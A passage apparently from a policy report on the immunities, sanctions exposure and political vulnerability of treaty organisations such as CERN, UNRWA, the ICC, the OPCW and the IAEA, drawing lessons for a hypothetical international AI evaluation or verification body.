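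The lower courts dismissed the case because they held that the 1945 act gave organisations the nearly absolute immunity that foreign governments had in 1945. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2019, by seven votes to one. The act gives organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments, and the court read this as the immunity governments have now, which does not cover some commercial activity.

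The villagers still lost. The lower court held in 2020 that their claim rested mainly on what had happened in India, while the relevant exception requires commercial activity in the United States. The appeal court agreed in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time. That defence would be much weaker for an AI evaluator that sold and carried out its tests from an office in San Francisco.

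### UNRWA in the American courts

A President can also dispute an immunity that an organisation thought it had. UNRWA, the UN's agency for Palestinian refugees, is not designated under the 1945 act and claims immunity under the 1946 convention as a "subsidiary organ" of the UN. In two lawsuits, victims of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and their families accuse the agency of helping Hamas. In the first, in New York, the US government changed its position in April 2025 and told the judge that UNRWA was not immune.

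Judge Analisa Torres dismissed the New York case later that year. She cited UN lawyers who said that even a largely autonomous subsidiary is not "completely independent", because its parent can restructure or close it (Al-Monitor, 2025). Debevoise & Plimpton's *District Court Reaffirms Immunity of UN Subsidiary Organs Under U.S. Law* (2025) notes that, under the ruling, the narrower immunity in the 1945 act is irrelevant where the UN convention applies. The plaintiffs appealed.

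The US government repeated its argument in the second case, in Washington, in April 2026. It argued that a subsidiary organ can only carry out functions that its parent has, and that the General Assembly may discuss, recommend and commission studies. UNRWA employs over 30,000 people and runs schools and clinics on about $1 billion a year, work that the government argued the Assembly could not have delegated.

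The government also relied on the 1949 resolution that created UNRWA, which never uses the term "subsidiary organ" and calls on governments to grant the agency immunity. UNRWA then made agreements about immunity with Egypt, Lebanon and Israel, which the government says would have been unnecessary if the UN convention already covered the agency. That inference is weak because states often make a second agreement to confirm or fill in the first, and CERN's protocol expressly allows them to.

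Transnational Litigation Blog's *On UNRWA's Immunity* calls part of the government's case "a radical distortion" of a well-established rule. But American courts give "great weight" to the executive's reading of a treaty, and the government argues that this applies even when the executive has changed its reading. UNRWA (2026) filed a reply on 24 April. The New York appeal and the Washington case were both pending that month, and neither seems to have been decided since.

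The government's theory would treat two kinds of UN AI body differently. The UN's scientific panel on AI reviews research and reports to the General Assembly, which fits even this narrow list of functions. An AI inspectorate created by Assembly resolution would be much more like UNRWA, because its field staff would do work that the Assembly cannot do itself. To be safe from lawsuits in American courts, it would need its own presidential designation, which a later President could withdraw.

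### People without a court

Immunity can leave someone with a good claim and no judge to hear it, as Oyarzábal told the International Law Commission. The usual reply is that organisations provide their own procedures for resolving claims. How well those procedures work depends on who is bringing the claim.

Staff are in the best position to have a dispute heard. CERN's 2004 protocol requires it to send disputes over employment contracts to an international administrative tribunal, normally that of the International Labour Organization. The tribunal's judges do not work for CERN. People employed by an outside firm are in a weaker position, as Waite and Kennedy found, because they may have to prove that they count as staff before they can use the staff procedure.

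Contractors can normally take disputes to arbitration, but the award can be hard to appeal. vLex's *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN* describes a consortium of five companies that claimed 430 million Swiss francs from CERN for the rising cost of its work. In 1991, five years after the consortium began arbitration, the arbitrators awarded it 45 million. It asked Switzerland's highest court to annul the award, but the court refused to consider the appeal because CERN was immune. The consortium did at least get a hearing, whereas Supreme was only offered a panel of people close to its opponent.

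People outside the organisation have the most to lose from its immunity. CERN's protocol requires it to provide an appropriate way to settle claims for damage, and the Gesetzblatt der DDR shows a similar duty for the IAEA in disputes "of a private character". But an injured person cannot easily enforce either duty, because the organisation is immune in the court that would have to order it to comply. Only a state can take CERN to arbitration for breaking the protocol. The villagers in Gujarat had access to the International Finance Corporation's internal watchdog, which criticised the project but could not award them damages.

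An organisation can also decide for itself whether to waive its immunity. vLex's *CERN Senior Official Immunity Case* summarises a 1964 case in which a creditor in Geneva tried to collect a debt and met a claim of immunity based on a senior CERN official's status. The immunity extended to the official's wife, though the couple had separated. The Geneva authority upheld the original summons but suspended enforcement until CERN decided whether to waive the immunity.

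The objection is a good argument for better procedures but a weaker one for abolishing immunity, since a national court can be partial too, especially when a domestic company is suing. An AI evaluator could easily repeat the failure, though. A developer that gives it access under a contract can insist on arbitration, but a developer whose publicly available model it tests without a contract can't, and neither can a person whose private data appears in a published test record. A claims procedure with independent arbitrators, open to anyone harmed by the evaluator's work, would cover both. In Europe it would also make the evaluator's immunity easier to defend.

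### Would inviolable archives protect a model?

An evaluator's most valuable possession may be a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Whoever has the weights can run the model without the developer's permission.

CERN's 2004 protocol has the most useful wording on archives, because it covers documents "in whatever form held by the Organization or belonging to it". Test logs on a hard disk clearly qualify. Model weights probably do too, but a litigant could argue that a file of billions of numbers is a tool, not a document. The evaluator would then have to rely on the clause that protects its property, which may not cover the weights because they normally belong to the developer. A headquarters agreement for an AI evaluator should therefore list model weights as part of the archives, whoever owns them.

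Much also depends on where the testing happens.

- On the evaluator's own servers, the weights are in its possession and inside its premises, so they have the strongest protection.
- On rented cloud servers, the evaluator's test results still belong to it, and the CERN wording protects them whoever holds them. The developer's weights are less certain, since a cloud company holds them and the evaluator does not own them. The cloud company's country must also have accepted the agreement.
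- If the evaluator only sends questions to a model on the developer's computers, the weights never enter its archives. A court can order the developer to produce them as if the evaluator did not exist.

Inviolability protects only the evaluator's own copy of a document from the courts. Results that the evaluator sends to a developer or a government may lose their protection. In 1988 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that documents the International Tin Council had given to outsiders, including its own member states, were no longer part of its inviolable archives. An evaluator with sensitive results could let governments read them at its offices without taking copies.

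The host state's security clause is harder to deal with. If a model can help someone design a pathogen, a government can plausibly treat a copy in its territory as a security matter. Under wording like Switzerland's, nothing in the agreement, including the article on archives, limits the government's right to take precautions. An evaluator would need a narrower clause, such as one that let officials cut a server's power and seal the room but never copy its contents.

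## Can one country's sanctions stop a treaty organisation?

One country's sanctions cannot dissolve a treaty organisation, but American sanctions can leave one without a bank, software or a way to pay its staff. The most serious test so far is the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. The United States is not one of its 125 member states. The US government began its current round of sanctions against the court's officials in February 2025 and put the whole court on its sanctions list on 9 October 2026. The court is still working, but American companies have until 7 April 2027 to end most of their business with it, so the worst effects are probably still to come.

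### From one prosecutor to the whole court

President Donald Trump's first administration sanctioned Fatou Bensouda, then the ICC prosecutor, and those sanctions lasted until Joe Biden became president, according to the Associated Press. Back in office, Trump signed Executive Order 14203 in February 2025. According to JURIST's *US imposes sanctions on two ICC judges who rejected Israeli challenge* (2025), the order allows sanctions on non-Americans who directly take part in an ICC investigation, arrest or trial of a "protected person" without the consent of that person's country. Protected persons are Americans and the nationals of US allies that have not accepted the court's jurisdiction. In practice, the dispute has been about American conduct in Afghanistan and Israeli conduct in Gaza.

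The order named only Karim Khan, the court's prosecutor. *Expert Declaration of Harold Hongju Koh in Support of Plaintiffs* (Koh, 2026) lists the additions up to December 2025. OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations; Venezuela-related Designation* (2026) lists the two names from August 2026.

| Date | Whom the United States sanctioned | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Prosecutor Karim Khan | 1 |
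| 5 June 2025 | Four judges | 5 |
| 9 July 2025 | Francesca Albanese, the UN's special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories | 6 |
| 20 August 2025 | Two judges and both deputy prosecutors | 10 |
| 4 September 2025 | Three Palestinian human rights groups | 13 |
| 18 December 2025 | Two judges | 15 |
| 18 August 2026 | The court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, Abdoulaye Seye | 17 |
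| 9 October 2026 | The court itself | 18 |

Secretary of State Marco Rubio sanctioned the two judges on 18 December 2025, three days after they voted to reject an Israeli appeal, and gave the vote as a reason. The equivalent for an AI evaluator would be sanctions on the scientists who signed an unwelcome test report.

In July 2026 the US government said openly that it wanted to get rid of the court, and Rubio promised to take it apart "brick by brick, if necessary" (JURIST, *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces*, 2026). Only the member states can dissolve the court, so the campaign had to work through them. The Zoryan Institute's *Rubio’s threat to dismantle the International Criminal Court is doomed to fail* (2026) reports that the measures under consideration included diplomatic calls on states to withdraw and pressure on those that rely on American military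 protection. A month later the US sanctioned Akane, a Japanese judge whom only Russia had sanctioned before (Shelton, *US imposes new sanctions on ICC president, senior lawyer*, 2026).

### How the sanctions work

The legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the President freeze foreign-owned property and forbid dealings with its owner once he has declared a national emergency over a threat from abroad. OFAC's *International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations* repeat Trump's finding of an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to American security and foreign policy. No judge has to approve such a finding, and the target gets no hearing before its name goes on the sanctions list.

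From that moment the order blocks the target's property within American reach. It also bars listed people and their immediate families from entering the United States, as Koh notes. The entry ban extends to anyone the Secretary of State determines to be an employee or agent of the court, even if they are not listed. A similar rule would keep a verification body's inspectors out of every data centre in the country.

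Wilfully violating the sanctions is a crime. DAWN (2026), a Washington group that campaigns for human rights in the Arab world, says the maximum penalty is twenty years in prison and that an American who handled the court's payroll could face it. Foreigners mainly risk being added to the sanctions list themselves, and giving "technological support" to someone on the list is sufficient grounds.

Licences determine how quickly these consequences take effect. When OFAC listed Akane and Seye, it gave Americans 30 days to wind up their business with them. During that time, OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026) allowed payments to the two only if the money went into a blocked account. For the court, OFAC allowed about six months to wind up business. The court has been on the list since October, although news reports often give 7 April 2027 as the date its sanctions "take effect". A temporary licence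 is delaying most of the consequences.

OFAC issued four general licences for the court on the day it put the court on its sanctions list. Their titles appear in OFAC's *Settlement Agreement between the U.S. Department of the Treasury's Office of Foreign* (2026). One authorises "certain transactions" with the court, and the others cover pension payments, some of the court's detainees, and "Telecommunications and Enterprise Software".

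In *‘Piece by piece’*, an Associated Press report, Quell (2026) wrote that the sanctions cut the court off from American technology companies. The Dutch daily *de Volkskrant* later read the software licence and found a large exception. American firms may go on supplying, developing and maintaining business software for the court, with no end date, according to Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), which relays the Dutch report. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but the licence's official title is consistent with this account. The court may therefore keep its email after April, though OFAC can revoke a general licence at any time.

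Anyone the general licences do not cover must apply for a specific licence. An association of prosecutors in international criminal law applied for one in April 2025, and OFAC's *License No. ICC-EO14203-1370890-1* now lets it, until 30 June 2027, carry out the transactions it described. The association used a New York law firm. A small evaluator would need a similar lawyer and could not be sure of getting an answer before its cloud contract ended.

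### Why immunity in The Hague does not help in Washington

The Rome Statute, which founded the International Criminal Court, grants the court the immunities it needs "in the territory of each State Party". The Netherlands has confirmed them in a headquarters agreement. The United States has accepted neither obligation, and no President has designated the court under the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945.

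Immunity from suit would not have helped the court much, because nobody is suing it. The sanctions are an order to banks and suppliers, which have no immunity. Even if the Dutch police comply fully with the headquarters agreement, a bank in New York can still refuse to send the court's money.

A broader immunity might do more. The 1946 convention on the UN's immunities protects the UN's property from interference by executive action as well as by courts, which should cover a freeze on its bank account. But even that clause would not oblige a company to sell the UN anything. An AI evaluator that negotiates immunities with Washington should ask for both this protection and a standing permission for Americans to do business with it.

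### Bank accounts, e-books and email

The Associated Press interviewed several of the sanctioned officials in December 2025. Karim Khan's bank accounts had been closed, and he had lost his US visa. The Canadian judge Kimberly Prost immediately lost the use of her credit cards. Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, stopped responding to her, and an e-book she had bought disappeared from her device. Nazhat Shameem Khan, a deputy prosecutor, said that when a card fails she cannot tell whether the cause is a glitch or the sanctions.

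Some of these people had hardly any business in the United States. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told *Le Monde* that the travel site Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. US sanctions on a person can disrupt transactions within Europe because so many of them pass through an American company.

In the best-known case, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft cancelled Karim Khan's email address at the ICC. Microsoft has said it never stopped its services to the ICC as a whole, but acknowledged that its talks with the court ended with the sanctioned official being disconnected. The two accounts are compatible, but they leave open whether Microsoft or the court took the final step. This matters to any organisation that wants to know whether a supplier could shut off its director's email without its involvement.

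The court took precautions before it knew whether sanctions could stop its work. In September 2025 Reuters reported that it had paid its staff for the rest of the year in advance, in case its banks stopped serving it. A month later the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package of open-source programs for email, documents and video calls from a company owned by the German government. Anyone may run and modify open-source software, so no single supplier can withdraw it.

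There is less evidence that the sanctions have harmed the court's cases. The Associated Press wrote that they had harmed a broad range of investigations, but most of its examples are personal. Prost said that she and her colleagues were "absolutely undeterred". The outsiders the court depends on may be easier to deter. The Coalition for the ICC's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) warns that civil society groups are finding it harder to file briefs, supply evidence or represent victims because they fear being sanctioned themselves. The coalition was campaigning for EU action, but the fear is reasonable, since three such groups had already been sanctioned.

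### The argument about non-members

The American objection starts from consent. An international tribunal can generally judge a state only if that state has agreed. The United States argues that the same should hold for a state's citizens, and that a court created by a treaty it never joined cannot try American soldiers. The U.S. State Department's *Advancing the United States’ Campaign to Address the Threat* (2026) calls the court's conduct an "assault on state sovereignty".

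The Rome Statute gives the International Criminal Court jurisdiction if the suspect is a national of a member state or the crime took place on a member state's territory. Afghanistan is a member, so the court would have jurisdiction over an American who tortured a prisoner there. In *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Marc Weller sets out the usual defence of this territorial rule. Afghanistan could try the American in its own courts without asking Washington, as any country can when a foreigner commits a crime on its soil. Any state may also try foreigners for genocide and grave war crimes committed anywhere. Weller argues that if each state can do this alone, states can jointly give the power to a common court.

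The disagreement is about whether a state can delegate its power to try foreigners to an international court. The United States can bargain with Afghanistan over a prisoner, offer a trade or demand a retrial. It cannot do this so easily with judges who answer to 125 governments, so delegation reduces the influence of the defendant's country. But no rule of international law guarantees that influence, and the argument for the court's jurisdiction seems stronger than the argument against it for ordinary soldiers. Serving heads of state are a harder case, because they are normally immune in foreign national courts, and a state cannot delegate a power it does not have.

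In a case about Myanmar, another non-member, the court also claimed to have "objective personality", meaning that it exists in law even for states that never joined. It relied on what the International Court of Justice had said about the United Nations in 1949. Weller finds this "somewhat daring", since the 1998 treaty conference was hardly comparable to the founding of the UN. He is also sceptical of the US claim that its troops need special protection because they serve the world's public purposes, citing Iraq, Venezuela and Iran.

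AI treaties could cause the same dispute. If Ireland joined an agreement that allowed inspections of large data centres and the United States did not, inspectors would soon visit a data centre in Dublin owned by an American company. Ireland would have the right to let them in, but the US government might still regard the inspection as an attack on the company.

### Lawsuits in American courts

Prost and two other judges, Solomy Balungi Bossa and Reine Alapini-Gansou, have sued Trump and several US departments in a federal court in New York. They want the court to lift the sanctions on them and strike down the order. The case was still pending on 9 October, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

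Koh, a Yale professor and former legal adviser to the State Department, is their unpaid expert. He says the order violates American obligations to cooperate with the UN, to respect the immunities of international organisations, and not to interfere when other states prosecute international crimes. He also points out that President Clinton signed the Rome Statute in 2000, although the United States never ratified it and told the UN in 2002 that it did not intend to. His point about immunity looks the hardest to win, because he relies on the UN Charter, whose clause on immunities covers the UN itself, and the ICC is a separate organisation.

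Even a judge who agreed with Koh might uphold the sanctions, because American courts will apply an act of Congress that conflicts with an earlier treaty. The Supreme Court also held in 2020 that foreign citizens abroad generally have no rights under the US Constitution.

Americans who work with the ICC are in a better position because they can rely on freedom of speech. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from enforcing the order against two human rights advocates who wanted to keep advising the prosecutor's office. Human Rights Watch (2026) and three other organisations filed a broader challenge on 11 August 2026. Freedom of speech would probably also be the best argument for AI safety researchers at an American university who wanted to keep helping a sanctioned evaluator, although it would not restore the evaluator's access to its bank account.

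### The Dutch government and the EU blocking statute

According to Quell, the Netherlands spent weeks preparing for the October sanctions. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, talked to the European Commission about the EU's blocking statute so that it could be used quickly if necessary. He also called the statute the "nuclear option".

The EU's blocking statute, a 1996 regulation, forbids people and companies in the EU to comply, directly or indirectly, with the foreign sanctions laws listed in its annex. Foreign judgments based on those laws have no effect in the EU, and a European company can claim damages for losses the laws cause. Executive Order 14203 is not in the annex, so a Dutch bank may still close the International Criminal Court's account because of the order. Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025) urged the EU to add the order to the annex. The United States sanctioned Al-Haq and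 two other Palestinian groups later that year.

Al-Haq concedes that countries have made little use of the statute and apply it in different ways. The Iran sanctions show why. In 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran, and the EU added the revived American sanctions to the statute's annex. The French oil company Total left Iran anyway, and SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected several Iranian banks. Losing the American market was a much greater danger to a large firm than a European fine.

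One case reached the EU's Court of Justice, after Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank's branch in Hamburg. The judges held in 2021 that a customer can rely on the statute in court, and that a company may have to prove it had another reason for cancelling. But they told the German court to consider whether keeping the customer would cost the company too much. Telekom Deutschland's parent, Deutsche Telekom, made about half its sales in the United States. The exception is likely to be most useful to firms with large US sales, and these include the ones that the ICC most needs to keep.

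The EU had apparently not activated the statute for the ICC by early December 2026. The Brussels Times' *European Parliament condemns US sanctions on International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that the chairs of five European Parliament bodies asked for activation in October. But on 9 November the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called activation a last resort, and the Commission said it had no definite date for it, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026).

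One argument for waiting is that activation would force every European bank that serves the court to break either European or American law, and some might quietly stop serving it beforehand. Activation could also spoil the talks with Washington. But DAWN argues that banks are moving closer to abandoning the court each day, and Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, wants the Commission to act before the American licence expires.

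When the Commission last updated the annex, on 6 June 2018, the change took effect only on 7 August, because the European Parliament and the member governments had two months to object. On the same schedule, the Commission would have to act by early February 2027 to meet that deadline, unless Parliament and the governments agreed to move faster.

The court's members have started with diplomacy. On 7 December they unanimously approved a contact group of up to eleven states, including the Netherlands, to talk to Washington. *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) reports that they did not adopt American demands to limit investigations of political and military leaders. Some may be willing to go further in private, as several diplomats say that the court's power to prosecute serving leaders of non-member states could be "clarified" (van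 den Berg, 2026, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*). The sanctions could then change what the court does without closing it.

### A bank that left Budapest

The International Investment Bank gave way much faster. The Soviet Union and its allies founded it by treaty in 1970, and in 2019 it moved its headquarters from Moscow to Budapest, where Hungary gave it generous immunities. By early 2023 the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Romania and Bulgaria had left or were leaving because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

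On 12 April 2023 the United States sanctioned the bank and three of its executives, saying that the bank's presence in Budapest helped Russia spy and gain influence in Europe. Hungary announced the next day that it would withdraw from the bank. Within about a week the bank said it would move to Russia because it could no longer operate in the EU.

The bank's immunities did not protect it either, but it also had weaknesses that the ICC does not share. It needed other banks for its daily business, whereas a court can hear a witness without one. Its most powerful member was Russia, and hardly any European government wanted to defend the bank. It survived as a legal entity only by moving to Russia, the country its critics had accused of using it. An AI evaluator that moved to the country accused of using it would keep its staff and servers but would probably lose the trust of every developer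 outside that country.

### A laboratory with a sanctioned member

SESAME is an international laboratory near Amman, Jordan, where scientists use intense X-rays to study materials, proteins and archaeological finds. It is modelled on CERN, and its members include Israel and Iran. The United States has sanctioned Iran but not the laboratory.

In 2012 Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey each promised $5 million towards construction. Sanctions kept Iran from transferring its share, because banks would not handle the money. They also made it hard for Iran to pay its annual dues. The laboratory opened anyway in 2017. It was short of money but could still hire staff, buy American equipment and keep its bank.

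Having a sanctioned member therefore causes different problems from being sanctioned. SESAME lost one member's money, while the ICC could lose its suppliers. An AI organisation with Iran as a member, which WAICO may become, would be in SESAME's position. It could keep Iran's contributions in a separate account in another currency, so that a bank that objected to them would have less reason to close its other accounts. It would also have to be careful about what it gave Iran in return, since training or computing time for an Iranian institute can breach American sanctions if an American company supplies it.

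### An evaluator without American cloud computing

An AI evaluator would be more exposed to sanctions than the ICC. ICC judges can write their rulings using German office software, but an evaluator needs large numbers of AI chips to run its tests, and many evaluators rent those chips from American cloud companies.

If OFAC listed such an evaluator, its cloud provider would have to suspend the account unless a licence allowed it to continue service, and tests in progress would stop. A customer whose contract is cancelled can normally download its files first, but the provider would probably treat a listed evaluator's files as blocked property, which has to stay where it is. The evaluator could lose access to years of test records even though they remained intact on a server in Virginia or Frankfurt.

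A licence like the ICC's might let the evaluator keep using its email and documents. The ICC licence's title mentions "enterprise software", though, and a provider's lawyers might well doubt that this covers thousands of rented processors. European and Asian cloud companies could offer replacements, but most of them also use American chips and might worry about losing their own supply if they helped a listed customer.

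The evaluator would also lose access to most of the models it was set up to test, since American developers would need a licence even to let it query a model online. It could still do useful work by downloading openly published models and testing them on its own machines. But this would leave out unreleased American models, which an outside evaluator can examine only if the developer gives it access.

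## Can a host country or a powerful member gain control of a treaty organisation?

A powerful member of a treaty organisation can have the organisation's head dismissed, withhold its dues or leave. A host state can refuse visas to people the organisation needs, and either the host or the organisation can end their relationship. These powers don't usually give one government full control, but they do give the staff a reason to consider that government's reaction before publishing a finding.

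### The dismissal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out inspections under the convention that bans chemical weapons. In May 2000 its members, including the United States, re-elected its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, by acclamation. By January 2002 the US government was trying to remove him.

*Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports that Washington accused Bustani of mismanaging the organisation's money and trying to get rid of his Australian deputy. Washington also objected that he had offered OPCW inspectors for work in Iraq against members' wishes. Bustani said he had made people in Washington uncomfortable because he was "too independent".

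The US complaint about money is hard to assess because the United States was also the largest contributor. The State Department said that the OPCW could carry out only 55 percent of the inspections it had planned for the year. Bustani replied that the United States had imposed an inadequate budget in 2001. The US share was 22 percent, and the country was behind on some of its dues. An OPCW official told Brugger that the United States had hinted it would not pay the rest if Bustani stayed.

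The United States first proposed a no-confidence motion in the 41-member Executive Council. Seventeen members voted for it, five voted against and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed the votes of two-thirds of all the council's members, or 28. The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* confirms that it failed, although the Acronym Institute describes it as carried.

The United States then called a special session of all member states, where dismissal needed only two-thirds of the votes cast for or against. On 22 April 2002 the session dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The OPCW had 145 members, according to the Associated Press (2002), so about a third of them had voted to remove its head. After the vote, a US official indicated that the United States would speed up payment of its arrears.

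Bustani took the OPCW to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which also hears employment disputes at CERN. The OPCW argued that Bustani, as director-general, was not a staff member and that his dismissal was a political decision, which no tribunal could review. In July 2003 the judges rejected both arguments. They held that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision, even if the reasons are political.

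The ILO Administrative Tribunal reasoned that a fixed term protects the head of an organisation from governments. If members could end the term whenever they liked, officials would be exposed to "pressures and to political change". Grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after the official had been able to answer the charges before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had no such hearing, and the tribunal never decided whether the American complaints were true.

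The tribunal set aside the dismissal and awarded him his salary up to May 2005, €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back, and a successor already held it. The OPCW had to pay the award, so the cost fell on all its members, including the states that had voted to keep him.

### Withholding dues

The United States can leave the OPCW short of money without any other member's vote, and it has done so again. In November 2026 the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mainly because the United States had not paid its full contribution, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). The new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December. The work at risk includes the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.

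The IAEA has a larger budget and a similar problem. Its members pay compulsory dues, called assessed contributions, which follow the UN's scale with some adjustments. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) sets a base rate of 25 percent for the United States, the member with the highest UN assessment. The proposed total for 2026 was about €439 million, so the American share is roughly €110 million, plus a small amount because richer members cover a discount that some others receive on the cost of inspections.

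In May 2026 members owed the International Atomic Energy Agency €124.2 million, nearly a third of the assessment for 2025. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) calls the increase in the amount owed unprecedented but gives no breakdown by country. A month later the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said it could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not paid for the year, including some of the largest contributors, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

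APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, by two former Australian officials, says that the United States and China together pay 45 percent of the IAEA's budget, that both increasingly pay late, and that the delays "amount to bullying behaviour". That may overstate the intention, since governments also pay late because of their own budget calendars, but the agency has to cut or postpone work whatever the reason.

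The IAEA's only penalty for unpaid contributions is that a member loses its vote once it is more than two years in arrears. At current rates, the United States could therefore withhold about €220 million, equal to half the agency's annual budget, and still vote on the agency's spending.

The US government has set conditions for paying what it already owes the UN. It paid nothing in 2025, according to Arab News' *US pays about $160m of the nearly $4 billion it owes*, and its arrears passed $4 billion in May 2026. In August it told Congress that it intended to pay $725 million. Dunyo IA's *U.S. Plans to Pay 725 Million Dollars Toward Debt Owed to UN* (2026) reports that the State Department made the payment conditional on further reforms and spending cuts. Reuters' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026) reports that the money arrived in September.

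Other governments target the funding of specific activities. GZERO Media's *The UN's major donor syndrome* cites research by Raphaël Viana David of a Geneva human rights organisation, who found that China and Russia had blocked or cut funds for UN investigations into human rights abuses. An AI verification body could face the same tactic if its members approved the budget for each inspection team separately.

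### Leaving

When a member leaves a treaty organisation, it gives up its vote, but the organisation loses that member's funding and often its consent to inspections. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the US government to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the UN system. The list includes the UN's climate treaty, its panel of climate scientists and the International Law Commission, whose draft guidelines on disputes with international organisations came out four months later. For the UN bodies, withdrawal means the United States stops taking part in or funding them as far as US law allows.

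The IAEA and the OPCW are not on the list. But a state's continued membership does not guarantee that it will pay its dues, as the OPCW's finances show. In October, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) described limits on US funding for two agencies that the State Department itself credits with advancing US national security.

An exit clause can do little to constrain a departing member, as the United States' withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) shows. The WHO's constitution does not mention withdrawal, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided it had paid its dues for the current year. It gave notice and left on 22 January 2026 with about $260 million unpaid. The WHO had no practical way to collect the debt or stop the departure. By then, it had already begun to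 cut about a quarter of its staff.

If the United States or China left an AI verification body, the body would lose funding and, normally, the right to inspect data centres in that country. Most of the world's largest data centres are in those two countries.

### Visas for New York

In 1947 the United States signed a headquarters agreement with the UN that limits its control over who may come to New York. American authorities may not obstruct the travel of members' representatives or other people the UN invites on official business. If these visitors need visas, the United States must grant them promptly and free of charge, whatever its relations with their governments.

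On 29 August 2025 the State Department said it was denying and revoking visas for Palestinian officials before the General Assembly's annual meeting. The decision affected President Mahmoud Abbas and about 80 others, though staff at the Palestinian mission in New York received waivers. The State Department accused the Palestinian leadership of undermining peace, partly by taking its case to international courts.

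Although Palestine is an observer rather than a UN member, the clause on invited persons covers its delegation. The United States defends visa refusals by citing the law by which Congress approved the agreement. That law reserves the country's right to protect its security and to control who enters any part of the United States outside the headquarters district and its immediate surroundings. The UN has never accepted that this allows the United States to refuse a visa for UN business. The agreement's wording favours the UN, since nobody can reach the headquarters without first entering the United States.

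The agreement provides for arbitration, and in 1988 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had to go to arbitration in a dispute over the Palestinian mission. But arbitration is too slow for a meeting three weeks away. The General Assembly instead voted 145 to 5 to let Abbas speak by video, and he did so on 25 September. When the United States refused Yasser Arafat a visa in 1988, the Assembly moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva.

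The UN could work around both refusals because it only needed to hear a speech. An AI evaluator that keeps unreleased models on computers without an internet connection could not let an excluded expert test them remotely. Its host could decide which nationalities worked on the most sensitive tests by delaying visas.

### Moving an office out of Egypt

The WHO's office for the eastern Mediterranean was in Alexandria when Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979. Arab governments in the region wanted to move it to Jordan in protest. Under the WHO's 1951 agreement with Egypt, either side could end the agreement with two years' notice, but only if they had first negotiated and failed to agree on a revision within a year. Members disagreed about whether these terms applied to moving the office, so in May 1980 they asked the International Court of Justice.

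In its advisory opinion of 20 December 1980, the court considered the broader question of what an organisation and its host owe each other when one of them wants to end the arrangement, and found three duties.

- The WHO and Egypt had to consult in good faith about whether and how the office could move.
- If the WHO decided on a move, they had to negotiate an orderly transfer that did as little harm as possible to the organisation's work and to Egypt's interests.
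- Whichever side wanted the move had to give the other reasonable notice.

The court did not say how long a "reasonable" period is, because that depends on the case, but it pointed to the periods in existing host agreements as a guide. The office stayed in Alexandria and later moved to Cairo.

The opinion helps organisations because the duties rest partly on general international law and also bind the host. A government that told an evaluation body to leave within a week would break international law even if their agreement didn't mention notice. But an advisory opinion is not binding, and the evaluator would probably have to leave before arguing its case. Its headquarters agreement should therefore set a notice period in months, long enough to build a secure computer room elsewhere and move the test records.

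### Iran closed its sites to inspectors

Iran, a member of the IAEA, has blocked the agency's inspections of sites on its territory without gaining any control over the agency. This is not an example of host-state control, because the IAEA's host is Austria, where it works normally.

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran's parliament then passed a law requiring the country's Supreme National Security Council to approve inspections, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) left. By November 2025 they had returned to many of the sites the attacks had not hit, according to the IAEA (2025). The agency's board adopted a resolution that month demanding information and access, and Iran responded by ending an inspection agreement it had made in September with Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general.

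A new war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear facilities. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that on 19 November the IAEA still had no access to the sites bombed in 2025. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency has never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared last year, and is "increasingly concerned" about it. Inspections continued at the Bushehr power station, as APLN noted in September.

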